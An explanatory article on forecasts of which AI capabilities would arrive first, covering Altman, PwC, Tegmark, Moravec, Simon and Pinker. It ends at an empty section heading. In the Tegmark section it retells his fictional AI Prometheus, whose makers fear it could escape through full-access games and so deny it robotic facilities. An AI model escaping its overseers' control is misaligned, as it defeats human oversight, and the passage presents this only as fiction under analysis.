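# The expected and actual order of AI capabilities: robots and driverless cars versus writing and coding

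## What does it mean for one AI capability to arrive before another?

Artificial intelligence (AI) improves faster at some tasks than at others, so machines take on some kinds of human work years before others. The order of arrival is the order in which capabilities reach a stated level of performance or use. Before 2022, many forecasters expected a physical-first order, in which machines would take over driving, robotics and routine work before writing, programming and art.

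Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, wrote *DALL•E 2* in April 2022, on the day OpenAI first showed the program of that name, which makes pictures from written descriptions. He wrote that the conventional wisdom a decade earlier was that AI would affect physical labour first, then cognitive labour, and then perhaps, some day, creative work. "It now looks like it's going to go in the opposite order." *SAM ALTMAN* (Ivanov, 2023) transcribes a longer spoken version, in which he divided the expected cognitive step into simpler work and then hard work such as programming, with creativity last, if ever.

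Altman's remarks from 2014 fit the old order only loosely. As president of the start-up fund Y Combinator, he told a Wall Street Journal conference that a computer doctor would beat a human at crunching numbers, but that no computer system was anywhere near good enough for cases that needed "judgment or creativity or empathy". Jones (2023), in *How Sam Altman got it wrong on a key part of AI*, treated this as a failed prediction. Read literally, it was a fair assessment of the computers of 2014. In a blog post that year, *AI*, Altman imagined "a very natural division of labor" between people and machines if computers never became creative, though he thought creativity would probably emerge from learning in some way that was not yet obvious. His examples of things a computer might never decide to do on its own were learning to drive a car and writing a novel, which are at opposite ends of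 the supposed order.

Altman had also changed his mind before DALL·E 2 appeared. In a passage from *Moore's Law for Everything* (Altman, 2021) that a reader posted to the Indie Hackers forum in March 2021, he expected software to read legal documents and give medical advice within five years, and to do assembly-line work within ten.

One executive's memory is weak evidence of what people thought in 2012. His 2022 statement is still a useful place to start, because checking it requires deciding what "physical", "cognitive" and "creative" cover, and when AI counts as having affected each of them.

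### Six families of capability

Altman's three categories are too coarse for this purpose. Driving a lorry and folding a shirt are both physical tasks, but they require different machines and are subject to different laws. Six narrower families of capabilities separate most of what forecasters argued about.

Two works supply concrete tasks. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 352 machine learning researchers in 2016 and asked when AI could feasibly do each of 32 precisely worded tasks, or milestones, and a few whole jobs. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, covers using statistical predictions to make decisions about individuals.

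| Family | What belongs to it | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | Cars, taxis and lorries on public roads | Doing the job of a truck driver |
| Handling objects and moving about | Robots that grip, sort, assemble or walk | Folding laundry at the speed and standard of a typical clothing-shop employee |
| Routine clerical work and narrow prediction | Processing records, scoring people for risk | Estimating how likely a person is to commit a crime |
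| Writing and conversation | Essays, stories, translation, answering questions | Writing a school history essay that earns a high grade and passes a plagiarism check |
| Programming | Writing and correcting software | Writing short, readable Python code that sorts a list |
| Images and music | Pictures, video, songs | Composing and recording a song good enough for the US Top 40 |

Some tasks fit more than one category. Grace and colleagues included the job of a telephone banking operator, which combines clerical work with conversation. An AI doing this job must serve customers without annoying them more than a human would, and must handle one-off requests such as a replacement card.

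Each family also contains easy and hard tasks. A school essay and a bestselling novel are both writing, but the researchers in the survey expected AI to manage the novel more than twenty years after the essay. A claim that writing came before driving therefore means little without a stated level of difficulty for each. *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* (Grace, 2015) makes a related point about the phrase "human-level AI". If skills develop at different rates, a machine that gains the last human skill will by then be far better than people at many others, as computers already are at arithmetic.

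Even when a capability is carefully defined, the wording of a question can change the forecast of when it will arrive. Grace and colleagues asked most respondents when unaided machines would accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked the rest when machines could do the same for every occupation. Although the two questions are logically similar, the average forecast gave a 50% chance within 45 years for the first and within 122 years for the second. If wording can move a date by 77 years, it can easily change which of two capabilities is forecast to arrive first, so a fair comparison has to word both tasks in the same way.

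### Three dates of arrival

The arrival of a capability can mean any of three events. The first demonstration happens when somebody shows the capability working once. A working product exists when a company offers it reliably. Wide use begins when a large share of the people who could use it do so.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor similarly distinguish between invention (new methods), innovation (products that use them) and diffusion (their spread through society). Jotwell, an online law journal, gives an example from legal software, in which building a new AI model is invention, turning it into a better legal research tool is innovation, and persuading many law firms to use the tool is diffusion. Invention matches the first of the three dates only loosely, because one invention can bring many capabilities, each with its own first demonstration.

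The gap between a demonstration and a working product can be wide. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the health-records company Epic that predicted sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing the tool had relied on a decision that came after the diagnosis it was supposed to make.

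Driving shows the same gap over a longer period. Developers put cars on the road, collected data, improved the software and then tried harder conditions. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, went through a similar loop in a few hours by playing against itself. The cars took more than two decades because safety limited how far each round could go beyond the last.

Whether an AI capability is in wide use can depend on whether we count users or hours of use. In August 2024, generative AI (programs that produce text, images and the like) was already in wide use by the first measure but far from it by the second. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a finding that 40% of US adults used it that month. Most used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

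Two capabilities can swap places. Suppose engineers are working on a robot that picks strawberries while a software firm works on a program that drafts wills.

| | Strawberry robot | Will-drafting program | Which is first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | Year 1 | Year 6 | Robot |
| Working product | Year 12 | Year 8 | Program |
| Wide use | Year 15 | Year 20 | Robot |

The robot picks one tray of fruit in a laboratory in year 1 but needs eleven more years to cope with rain, leaves and bruising. The program that drafts wills starts later but goes on sale sooner, because a customer can read the draft and correct it. The robot then reaches widespread use first, because a handful of large growers own most of the fields and buy robots quickly, while solicitors and courts take twelve years to trust a will that a machine wrote. "Arrival" could therefore mean the first success in a laboratory,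 the first sale or widespread use. The six families make fifteen pairs, and comparing each pair on all three dates gives forty-five separate questions about which came first.

When Altman said in 2022 that the expected order had reversed, his evidence for images was a demonstration. He called the release of DALL·E 2 a research launch and hoped for a product that summer. He also distinguished between helping with a job and finishing it. Copilot, a programming assistant, made coders more productive but was "still very far from being able to create a full program", Altman wrote, while DALL·E 2 could produce a complete picture. Judged by whether AI could finish the job, images were ahead of programming in 2022, even though programmers already had a tool to work with.

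Forecasts can still be ambiguous about what counts as arrival. In June 2025, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that agents able to do real cognitive work had arrived that year and had permanently changed programming, and that robots able to do tasks in the real world might arrive in 2027. Industrial robots had already been welding car bodies for decades, so he presumably meant general-purpose robots that work outside factory safety cages, but the sentence leaves unclear whether he expected a demonstration, a product or wide use in 2027.

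### Rules, examples and raw text

Arguments about order often depend on how a machine acquires a skill. For most of the history of computing, a programmer had to write down every step, and economists built a theory of automation on that fact. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) argued in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* that computers replace workers in tasks that follow explicit rules, and assist them in nonroutine problem-solving and complex communication. Labour economists call a task routine if a programmer could write out its rules.

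A task is routine in this sense if it can be done by following explicit rules, whether or not it is dull. Adding up a payroll is routine. Cleaning hotel rooms is repetitive but not routine, because nobody can write rules that cover every mess a guest might leave. Routine tasks can be mental or manual, and Autor and colleagues counted both. So a forecast that routine work will be automated first differs from a forecast that physical work will be, although the two are conflated in the physical-first order.

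Tacit knowledge is the main reason why rules cannot cover every case. It is know-how that people use but cannot fully state, and it includes both bodily skills, such as riding a bicycle, and taste, such as telling a good sentence from a clumsy one. The point about bodily skills is close to Moravec's paradox, the claim that reasoning tasks people find hard are easy for computers, while perception and movement, which people find easy, are hard for computers.

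Machine learning doesn't need written rules, such as a description of what a platypus looks like. In its older and simpler form, a person collects examples and labels each with the right answer, such as "platypus" or "otter" for a photograph. The program predicts a label, compares it with the right one, and adjusts its internal numbers to make the next prediction a little more accurate. But a person had to label every example, and in 2016, Grace and colleagues noted, such systems often needed hundreds of examples for a classification task.

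Self-supervised learning needs no labels because the raw data supplies the correct answers. Given the first four words of "The ship left the harbour", the program assigns each word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training then raises the probability of the actual fifth word, "harbour", and lowers the rest. This process is repeated across an enormous quantity of text.

A language model is a program that has learned to predict text in this way. To write, it picks a likely next word, adds it to the text so far, and predicts again from the longer passage. GPT-4, the model behind one version of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, is a large example. Computer code is also text, so the same procedure works on it. A machine may therefore be able to learn a task whose rules nobody can write down, but only if there are examples to learn from.

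### Why the order matters apart from the dates

A forecaster can get every date wrong and still get the order right. If she expects each capability ten years too soon, she has misjudged the pace of progress, but her forecast still lists the capabilities in the correct order. If she gets the order wrong, she has misjudged which tasks are harder for machines, and moving all her dates by the same amount would not fix it.

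The two errors also have different consequences. People who prepare too early for the right capability can wait or slow down, but people who prepare for the wrong one have trained, regulated or tested for something else. Grace and colleagues opened their report with driving: the technology might replace millions of driving jobs within a decade, and society would have to rebuild infrastructure, protect vehicles from hackers and adapt its laws. Those preparations are sensible, but almost none of them apply to a program that writes essays. A liability rule for driverless lorries doesn't help a school whose pupils hand in machine-written homework, and five years of collision tests don't teach a safety engineer how to catch a chatbot giving dangerous advice. A college that closed its course for lorry drivers in 2016 and expanded the one for illustrators would have been acting on the common view,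 and its students would have borne the risk.

This argument rests on reasoning about how planning works, without data on how many courses were closed or laws misdirected. There are also reasons to think that the order sometimes doesn't matter. In October 2023 Altman told the Wall Street Journal's conference that the speed of the change is what society has to confront, as Jones reported. Some preparation is also useful whichever job goes first. For example, the tax on capital that Altman proposed in 2021 would raise money whether machines displaced drivers or copywriters. Order matters most for commitments that concern one kind of work and take years to undo, such as a professional degree, a licensing law or a long programme of safety research.

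## How common was the expectation that robots and driverless cars would come first?

Altman did not name anyone who held the conventional wisdom he described from a decade earlier. If most people expected physical work to be automated first, that prediction should appear often in what they published about automation before 2022. Twelve forecasts and theories from 1997 to 2021 provide a rough check. At most one of them predicts that machines will drive or handle objects before they write, program or make art, although several of the writers expected creative work to be automated last.

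### How to sort a forecast

Few authors ranked a full list of capabilities, so a simple way to compare their forecasts is to group five of the six families of capability into two kinds of work. Driving and handling objects count as physical work, and writing, programming, images and music count as language and creative work. The sixth, routine clerical work, doesn't help distinguish the forecasts because everyone in the sample who mentioned it expected machines to take it over early.

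A forecast then falls under one of four headings:

- physical-first, if some language or creative work comes last and none of it comes before any physical work;
- language-first, if some physical work comes last and none of it comes before any language or creative work;
- mixed, if the two kinds of work overlap in time or share last place;
- no order given, if the author did not compare them.

A forecast of driverless lorries in 2025 and a good machine-written novel in 2040 is physical-first. If the forecaster also expects robots to clean houses in 2045, the forecast is mixed, because the novel falls between two kinds of physical work. This rule is strict, but Altman's claim was about a whole sequence, and a forecaster who expected lorries before the novel and house-cleaning after it did not share that claim.

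### Twelve forecasts from 1997 to 2021

Five of the twelve are theories of which tasks are hard to automate. Brundage (2015) reviewed them in *Modeling Progress in AI* and found that they disagreed. Frank Levy and Richard Murnane (2004) thought routine tasks were more susceptible to automation than nonroutine ones. David Autor (2013), an economist, thought new tasks were safer than long-established ones. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne (2013) named three bottlenecks: social intelligence, creative intelligence, and perception and manipulation (seeing things and handling them). Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee (2014) thought creativity would protect a job, but admitted a lot of uncertainty. Daniela Rus (2015), a roboticist, thought some kinds of perception and manipulation suited machines and others suited people, and she added abstraction and creativity to the hard tasks.

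Brundage also covered a study by David Deming (2015), who found that jobs drawing on social intelligence had been safer in recent decades. The count excludes this finding because it is about the past.

The other seven forecasts come from five sources:

- Hans Moravec, a roboticist, compared the progress of computers to a flood in 1997.
- Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist, told a scientific meeting in 2016 that machines would before long outperform people at almost any task, in a speech that Walsh, in *More than programming?*, quotes.
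- Altman supplies two, his blog post of 2014 and his essay of 2021.
- Max Tegmark, a physicist, also supplies two, because the argument of his book *Life 3.0* (2017) and the short story that opens it have different orders.
- PwC, an accounting and consulting firm, published *Will robots really steal our jobs?* in 2018.

| Forecast | What comes first | What comes last | Words or dates that show it | Order |
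|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1997 | Arithmetic, memorising | Locomotion, hand-eye coordination, social interaction | "Lowlands" against "high mountain peaks"; the peaks go under within about 50 years | Mixed |
| Levy and Murnane, 2004 | Routine tasks | Nonroutine tasks | Routine tasks more susceptible, in Brundage's summary | None given |
| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | Work without the three bottlenecks | Social and creative work, perception and manipulation | "Bottlenecks" over the next two decades | Mixed |
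| Autor, 2013 | Long-established tasks | New tasks | New tasks less susceptible | None given |
| Brynjolfsson and McAfee, 2014 | Uncreative work | Creative work | Creativity separates safer jobs from vulnerable ones | None given |
| Altman, 2014 | Crunching numbers | Not stated | Driving and novel-writing both appear as things a computer might never choose to do | None given |
| Rus, 2015 | Some kinds of perception and manipulation | Other kinds, abstraction, creativity | Different kinds suit people and machines | Mixed |
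| Vardi, 2016 | Not stated | Not stated | "Almost any task" | None given |
| Tegmark's argument, 2017 | Chess, translation, driving | AI design, and apparently book writing | Machines already "good or excellent" at driving | Physical-first |
| Tegmark's story, 2017 | Programming, then online piecework and films | New hardware | Films within days, hardware over months | Language-first |
| PwC, 2018 | Calculation, then clerical work | Driving and construction; professional work stays safest | Early 2020s, late 2020s, mid-2030s | Mixed |
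| Altman, 2021 | Reading legal documents, medical advice | Assembly-line work | Five years against ten | Language-first |

One forecast is physical-first, two are language-first and four are mixed. The other five give no order between the two kinds of work.

This sample wasn't chosen at random, so the proportions don't measure what people in general believed. Two authors appear twice. Economists and technologists wrote nearly all of it, and it contains no newspaper coverage, government reports or carmakers' announcements. Altman was also describing the views of about 2012, and Moravec wrote fifteen years before that. But none of the five entries closest to 2012, which date from 2013 to 2015, is physical-first. Two are mixed and three give no order.

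### PwC put clerks before drivers

PwC's report is the most detailed of the twelve. PwC used data from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, on the tasks that more than 200,000 workers in 29 countries did at work. It estimated the share of existing jobs at high risk of automation, meaning a probability of 70% or more, in three overlapping waves. The percentages below are cumulative, so each row includes the jobs in the rows above it.

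| Wave | Dates | Work affected | All jobs at high risk | Clerical jobs at high risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | To early 2020s | Simple calculation, analysis of structured data | 3% | 10% |
| Augmentation | To late 2020s | Filling in forms, exchanging information, robots moving goods in warehouses | 20% | 49% |
| Autonomy | To mid-2030s | Driving, construction, work needing manual dexterity | 30% | 54% |

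The algorithm wave consists of software, despite the word "robots" in the title. PwC expected it to affect financial services most, with 8% of jobs in finance and insurance at high risk. PwC also expected clerical workers to face the most risk through the 2020s. By the end of that decade, about nine tenths of the clerical jobs it thought vulnerable by the mid-2030s would be at high risk. Machine operators and assemblers, who make up 43% of employment in transport and storage, would face a higher risk than clerical workers only in the 2030s.

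In its New Zealand results, published in Scoop's *Research finds 1/4 of NZ roles could be automated by 2030s*, PwC placed semi-autonomous vehicles in the augmentation wave and fully driverless ones in the last wave, autonomy. The distinction matters to people who drive for a living because a semi-autonomous lorry still has a driver.

PwC also expected some programming to be automated before driving. It predicted less need for many programming languages during the augmentation wave, partly because software would take over repeatable programming tasks and partly because machines would build and redesign learning algorithms themselves. For these two tasks, PwC's forecast was roughly the reverse of the physical-first order, four years before Altman declared that order overturned.

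PwC's forecast comes closest to the old expected order when it comes to writing. It put only about 10% of professionals' jobs and 6% of senior officials' and managers' jobs at high risk of automation by the mid-2030s, against 64% for machine operators and assemblers. It attributed the gap partly to the tasks involved. Professionals spent almost twice the average share of their time on what PwC called literacy skills. Workers in education, the sector with the lowest share of jobs at high risk (8%), spent about twice the average.

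This is weaker evidence about writing than it looks. In PwC's data, professionals spent only about 7% of their time on literacy tasks and most of it on routine tasks, management, social skills and calculation. PwC inferred that people in jobs with a lot of reading and writing would be fairly safe, partly because it thought educated workers adapt more quickly and hold senior roles that would still need human judgement. It did not predict when a machine would be able to write a decent report.

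PwC's results therefore contain two rankings. The waves rank jobs by when automation arrives, with clerks before drivers. The totals for the mid-2030s rank jobs by how much of the work is eventually at risk, with machine operators at the top. Someone who saw only the totals could easily conclude that PwC expected physical work to be automated first. PwC's press release, *What jobs first at risk from automation?* (2018), covered both timing and eventual risk. It said that women might face more risk over the next five to ten years, for example in clerical roles, and that less educated men would face the most in the long run.

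PwC's advice mostly followed the long-run totals, although its dates implied that clerks would need retraining sooner than drivers. The firm suggested retraining truck drivers for service jobs where social skills and "the human touch" mattered, and teaching people creativity, problem solving and flexibility.

PwC dated its waves by when they would mature across whole economies, which is close to wide use. It based its estimates mainly on technical feasibility, but warned that law, cost and organisation could slow automation. It also noted that companies were already piloting some of the technologies in the autonomy wave. PwC could therefore expect drivers to be among the last to feel the effects even if a driverless car had been on the road for years.

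### Tegmark had two orders in one book

Tegmark took his picture of progress from Moravec, who imagined a landscape in which height represents human ability. Arithmetic and memorising are lowlands, chess and theorem proving are foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are mountain peaks. Computers are a flood slowly rising over the landscape. By 1997 the water had reached the foothills, and Moravec expected it to cover the peaks by about 2047.

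Moravec expected walking and handling objects to be among the last skills machines would master. He expected fluent conversation on every topic to arrive about as late, writing that machines will "interact as intelligently as any human on any subject" only when the water covers the highest peaks. His order therefore puts neither physical skills nor language as a whole first.

Twenty years later, Tegmark drew the landscape for *Life 3.0*. *AI: The Great Flood* (2023), by Alan Thompson, a writer on AI, reproduces the drawing and the passages around it. In Tegmark's version, height stands for how difficult a task is for computers, and sea level for what computers can already do. Programming and book writing appear to be on high ground. But in a passage that the study guide SuperSummary quotes, Tegmark listed driving among the things machines were by then "good or excellent" at, along with chess,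 translation, image captioning and cancer diagnosis.

That makes Tegmark's argument the only physical-first entry in the table, and it is a marginal one because it rests on driving alone. The landscape he borrowed had locomotion and hand-eye coordination on its peaks, among the last abilities computers would reach. A reader who counts those abilities would call his order mixed, which would leave no physical-first forecast in the sample. The driving entry also depends on what counts as good driving. Chess programs had been beating the best human players since the 1990s, whereas a car in 2017 could be called a good driver only in the sense that somebody had shown it driving well under suitable conditions.

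The story at the front of the book has a very different order. In the version published in the magazine Nautilus as *The Last Invention of Man*, a secret team inside a technology company builds an AI called Prometheus and trains it above all to program other AI systems. When the team starts it up one Friday morning, it is slightly worse than they are at programming AI systems but far faster. By mid-afternoon it has redesigned itself several times and scores far higher on tests than before. That evening it begins earning money on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs such as transcribing recordings, classifying images and describing web pages. It can do acceptable work in about half the job categories, and the team's income rises to about a million dollars a day.

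The team then considers what Prometheus should make next, including games, music, films, software, books, articles, share trading and inventions. Computer games look most profitable, but a security specialist talks her colleagues out of them because games need full access to a player's computer and could give Prometheus a way to escape. The team wants valuable products that are purely digital, to avoid slow manufacturing, and easy for people to understand, so that nothing dangerous can hide in them. It settles on animated films. Prometheus finishes its first on Sunday, and within three months the films bring in over $100 million a day. Human engineers then build new hardware over a period of months, since the team refuses to give Prometheus its own robotic construction facilities.

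Programming, piecework and film-making thus all come before new machinery, but this order reflects business decisions and only partly difficulty. The team makes films before games because it fears that Prometheus, the AI, will escape. Robotic construction waits for the same reason, and also because physical products take time to make. Prometheus is bad at films at first. In Tegmark's telling, writing an interesting screenplay is as hard as writing a book, and the AI needs to study a few hundred films before it gets good at predicting what audiences will like.

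The two orders can both be true because Tegmark's landscape includes a tipping point, when machines become able to design AI. Until then, people have to do the work of improving AI, and it progresses slowly from easy tasks to hard ones. After that, machines may improve each other and could master the remaining tasks very quickly. The story opens at about that point. Whether books are harder than driving matters a great deal if AI takes decades to get from one to the other, but hardly matters if it learns to read and write on a Friday and finishes a film by Sunday.

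Tegmark's story shows that a writer in 2017 could describe a machine writing software and making films before it built anything, and expect readers of a popular book to find that believable. But he was telling a story, not forecasting that AI would enter the economy through cartoons.

### Was it the conventional wisdom?

Altman's old order has two steps, which are worth checking separately. Physical labour goes before cognitive labour, and creative work comes last.

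None of the twelve forecasts clearly predicted that physical labour in general would be automated before cognitive labour in general. PwC expected clerical work to be automated before driving, and Moravec expected machines to master chess and theorem proving before walking. Even Tegmark, who counted driving among the things machines could already do, put theorem proving and cancer diagnosis in the same group. In his own 2021 essay, Altman expected AI to do legal work before assembly-line work.

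Creative work was much more often expected to come late. Five of the six entries that take a position on it expected this. Frey and Osborne, Brynjolfsson and McAfee, and Rus all expected creativity to resist automation. PwC said creativity, social skills and empathy would be hard for machines to replace directly, even with the advances it thought possible over the next ten to twenty years. Tegmark's drawing is the fifth, if book writing is as high up as it appears to be. His story is the only clear exception.

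A looser rule would raise the count to three out of twelve. Driving a lorry isn't usually creative, so Brynjolfsson and McAfee arguably implied a physical-first order. Levy and Murnane could also count, because the physical-first order has routine work automated early too. But this rule would stretch the term "physical-first", because routine work and physical work are not the same thing.

Specialists in the mid-2010s don't seem to have thought they had an agreed order. Brundage wrote that the rival theories implied different things about which jobs machines would take. He also objected that they all assumed a particular state of the art and didn't allow for it to change over the coming decades. He thought it would be useful to have a plausible sequence in which tasks become easy to automate, even one without dates.

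Consultants also thought machines could take over some professional office work. Walsh reports that James Manyika and colleagues, working for the consultancy McKinsey, estimated in 2017 that lawyers spent about a quarter of their time on tasks that machines could take over in the near future. An estimate for one profession doesn't show which jobs machines would take over first, but it is hard to reconcile with a settled belief that thinking jobs were safe until robots had taken all the others.

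The expectation may have been more common outside this kind of writing. Grace and colleagues opened their report with driving jobs, presumably thinking that readers would find the expectation familiar. In 2023, Walsh warned that the future isn't as simple as robots replacing manual workers while office workers are safe. He also thought that office workers were perhaps less confident about their jobs than a decade earlier, and that graphic designers had perhaps not worried much until programs such as DALL·E arrived. These are one computer scientist's impressions and aren't based on a survey.

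Robots may also have seemed closer because people published more schedules for them. Brundage noted in 2015 that robotics had detailed roadmaps, with milestones five, ten and fifteen years out, and that he knew of no equivalent for AI. The milestones mostly seemed to rest on intuition, but predicted dates would still have been much easier to find for robots than for a machine that could write.

The belief that creative work would be automated late can fairly be called "conventional wisdom", at least among people who wrote about automation for a living. This sample provides very little evidence that it was also conventional wisdom to expect machines to take over physical labour before cognitive labour. Newspapers and carmakers' promises might provide more.

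## Who expected thinking and language to be automated before physical work?

Several well-known writers expected thinking to be automated before physical work, the earliest of them in the 1950s. Herbert Simon, Hans Moravec and Steven Pinker all thought that machines would reason well before they could see, walk and handle objects as people do. They were right that robots would lag. But Moravec and Pinker thought everyday language was also very hard for machines, so neither expected a computer to write a good essay before a robot could clear a table. The forecasters who expected language itself to be automated first wrote much later, in 2020 and 2021.

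### Simon expected machines to match the brain before the hand

Simon helped found AI research and later won the Nobel prize in economics. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes a 1957 speech he wrote with Allen Newell. In it he said that the world already had "machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that their abilities would grow rapidly. Simon and Newell thought computers had already started on creative work, which most later writers on automation expected to be automated last.

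Simon made more detailed predictions in a 1960 essay, *The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?*, which looked ahead to 1985. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, quotes three that bear on the order:

- Machines would probably duplicate the brain's problem-solving and information-handling within ten years.
- Engineers were "much further from replacing the eyes, the hands, and the legs".
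- In much less than twenty-five years, machines would be technically able to perform every human function in an organisation.

So Simon expected thinking to be automated by about 1970 and everything else, including work done with the eyes and hands, by about 1985. His dates were badly wrong. More than forty years after the essay, Langlois wrote that machines were still far from matching human perception and movement, and that whether they had matched human thought depended on how one defined a match. But in 1994 Simon told Omni magazine that all his predictions had come true except the one about a computer beating the world chess champion, which was off "by only a factor of 4".

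His forecast for jobs had a different order from his forecast for machines. When he listed what people still did best compared with machines, he put the flexible use of the brain first, ahead of the senses, hands and legs. This is consistent with his claim that the brain would be easier to copy, because the list was about comparative advantage. Employers should give a machine the work where its lead over people is largest, even if it is better than people at everything.

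Simon's example was a computer that does arithmetic a thousand times faster than a bookkeeper and takes dictation a hundred times faster than a stenographer. If the two workers earn the same, an hour of computer time saves 1,000 hours of wages in bookkeeping but only 100 in dictation. A firm with limited computer time will therefore use it for bookkeeping and hire people to take dictation, even though the computer is faster at both.

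Simon also pointed out that engineers can simplify a machine's surroundings if they can't make the machine adaptable. Langlois gives the example of railways, where companies laid track because locomotives can't cross rough ground. Similarly, a factory can automate a physical job without building anything like a human hand, by having the same part always arrive in the same position. Ordinary roads are much harder to simplify, and Langlois gives driving on American roads, which engineers designed for human drivers, as an example of work that is costly to automate.

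As Langlois reads him, Simon therefore expected people to move out of assembly work and routine maintenance and into design, management and personal service. "Perhaps more of us will be salesmen," Simon wrote. He expected machines to match human thinking before other abilities, but he expected jobs to shrink in something closer to the physical-first order. Langlois thought the jobs forecast had held up remarkably well, since it described the service economy decades in advance.

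### Moravec's paradox and the evolutionary explanation

By 1983 the idea that reasoning was the easy part was familiar enough for Newell to call it a myth of the field. Moravec put the idea in its best-known form in his book *Mind Children* (1988), and it became known as Moravec's paradox. He wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. Normal Tech's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* reproduces this passage and the explanation that Moravec gave for it, which runs as follows:

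1. The large sensory and motor parts of the human brain hold about a billion years of evolved experience of the world and how to survive in it.
2. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so people have not yet mastered it.
3. People are therefore superb at seeing and moving, and poor at reasoning.
4. They judge how hard a task is by how hard it feels. Picking up a cup feels easy because the brain is so good at it, and proving a theorem feels hard because the brain is bad at it.
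5. A machine inherits none of this experience. To match people at picking up a cup, engineers have to reproduce the results of a very long process of evolution. To match them at proving theorems, they only have to equal a beginner.

Moravec also compared abilities by the amount of nervous tissue they need. According to *Robots That Rove*, the smartest insects have about a million brain cells, while image-forming vision needs about a billion. Arithmetic needs very little. In 1989 a computer calculated pi to more than a billion decimal places. The longest calculation by hand, which William Shanks finished in 1873 after several years, reached 707 places and was wrong after the 527th.

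These comparisons implied that the paradox was temporary, and that physical work would be hard to automate only until computers became powerful enough. In 1988 Moravec estimated that a machine would need ten trillion arithmetic operations a second to imitate a whole brain, or the power of about ten thousand Cray supercomputers. He later raised the estimate to about 100 trillion instructions a second and judged that the personal computers of 1999 were a million times too weak. He noted that computer power for a given price was doubling every year. A millionfold increase takes about twenty doublings, so he expected computers to close the gap in two or three decades.

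The paradox was right about board games. Computers could choose good chess moves long before robots could reliably move the pieces on an ordinary board. It was less accurate about perception, which Moravec had grouped with movement as a skill of a one-year-old. According to Normal Tech, programs suddenly became much better at recognising objects around 2012 and 2013. Machines could recognise a cup well before they could dependably pick up any cup on a cluttered table.

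Moravec's explanation also has an internal tension, because he thought that reasoning worked only with the support of a much older, mostly unconscious knowledge of the world. If that is true, a program that can reason but lacks this knowledge should fail at any problem that calls for common sense. The reasoning programs he praised, such as STRIPS from the 1970s, solved problems like how to stack blocks in a given arrangement, where a programmer could supply every relevant fact in advance. Their success was good evidence that machines would do well at closed puzzles, but much weaker evidence about legal advice or scientific research. Normal Tech gives this as one of its reasons for doubting that the paradox can predict anything.

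### Pinker put receptionists with gardeners and cooks

Pinker, a psychologist who studies language, applied the same idea to jobs in *The Language Instinct* (1994). He wrote that the main lesson of thirty-five years of AI research was that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard". He expected new machines to threaten the jobs of stock analysts, petrochemical engineers and parole board members, while gardeners, receptionists and cooks would be secure for decades.

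His evidence was that programs already did better than most experts at investing pension funds and recommending treatments for bacterial infections, while household robots existed only in science fiction. The robots in car advertisements welded and sprayed paint, which did not require them to see, hold or place anything.

Thirty years later, gardeners and cooks still do most of their work by hand, so Pinker was right about them. He was too confident about receptionists, because recorded menus and websites took over part of their work well before chatbots could hold a conversation. When ChatGPT appeared in 2022, the programs that impressed him in 1994 had still not replaced the analysts, engineers and parole boards he mentioned. He was roughly right that analysts were in danger, but the danger only became serious with a different technology.

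Pinker listed receptionists among the safe jobs because he thought language was hard for computers. He wrote that recognising a face, lifting a pencil, walking across a room and answering a question, which any four-year-old can do, pose some of the hardest problems in engineering. He suggested defeating a computer by asking it whether Chicago is bigger than a breadbox, or whether Susan's head goes with her when she goes to the store.

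He also explained what makes a sentence difficult for a machine. A program can easily remember which phrases are unfinished, which people find hard, but it has trouble deciding how each new word fits the grammar, which people do easily. In "The guard saw the thief with the torch", for example, the grammar allows either of them to be holding the torch. A reader who knows that the guard was searching a dark cellar resolves the ambiguity without noticing it, but a program needs to have that knowledge and identify it as relevant.

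Pinker concluded from the conversation programs of the time that no serious engineer would predict that machines would soon match people at understanding language. The Loebner Prize offered $100,000 for a program that could pass as human. The organisers knew that no entrant could win it, so they offered $1,500 for an easier version in which judges had to stick to one topic and avoid trick questions. After about seven minutes with each contestant, the judges ranked every human as more humanlike than every program. About half of the judges did mistake the winning program for a person, but its programmer had chosen "whimsical conversation" as the topic, which excused replies that made no sense.

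### On which side did the older writers put language?

All three writers mentioned particular tasks that involve language, which makes it possible to check where they placed it.

| Writer | Task | What he expected |
|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1960 | Taking dictation | Computers might do it far faster than people, but firms could still hire more stenographers |
| Simon, 1960 | Handling employees' grievances | Executives would keep this work and leave investment decisions to computers |
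| Moravec, 1997 | Conversation on any subject | Machines would manage it only when they had mastered nearly everything else |
| Pinker, 1994 | Taking dictation | A good automatic stenographer was "not just around the corner" |
| Pinker, 1994 | Answering a simple question | As hard for machines as walking across a room |

Pinker classed language as hard to automate, along with perception and common sense. Moravec did the same, at least for open-ended conversation, which his flood metaphor placed among the last abilities machines would reach. Both men predicted that robots would be slow to arrive, but neither predicted that fluent writing would come early. A reader who trusted them in 2019 would have expected machine-written essays to take about as long as housework robots.

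Simon may have been the only one of the three to expect language before physical work. He predicted that by 1970 machines would duplicate the brain's ability to solve problems and handle information, which would presumably include using language. But he didn't single out language, and the jobs he expected people to keep mostly involved talking to other people. His date was also half a century too early.

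Pinker's forecast can be tested without settling what understanding is, because his examples were practical tasks, such as answering a child's question or doing a receptionist's job. One could argue that he was writing about understanding, and that a program can produce fluent sentences without it. That argument may defend his account of the human mind, but it doesn't defend his forecast about those tasks.

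### Forecasts from 2019 to 2021

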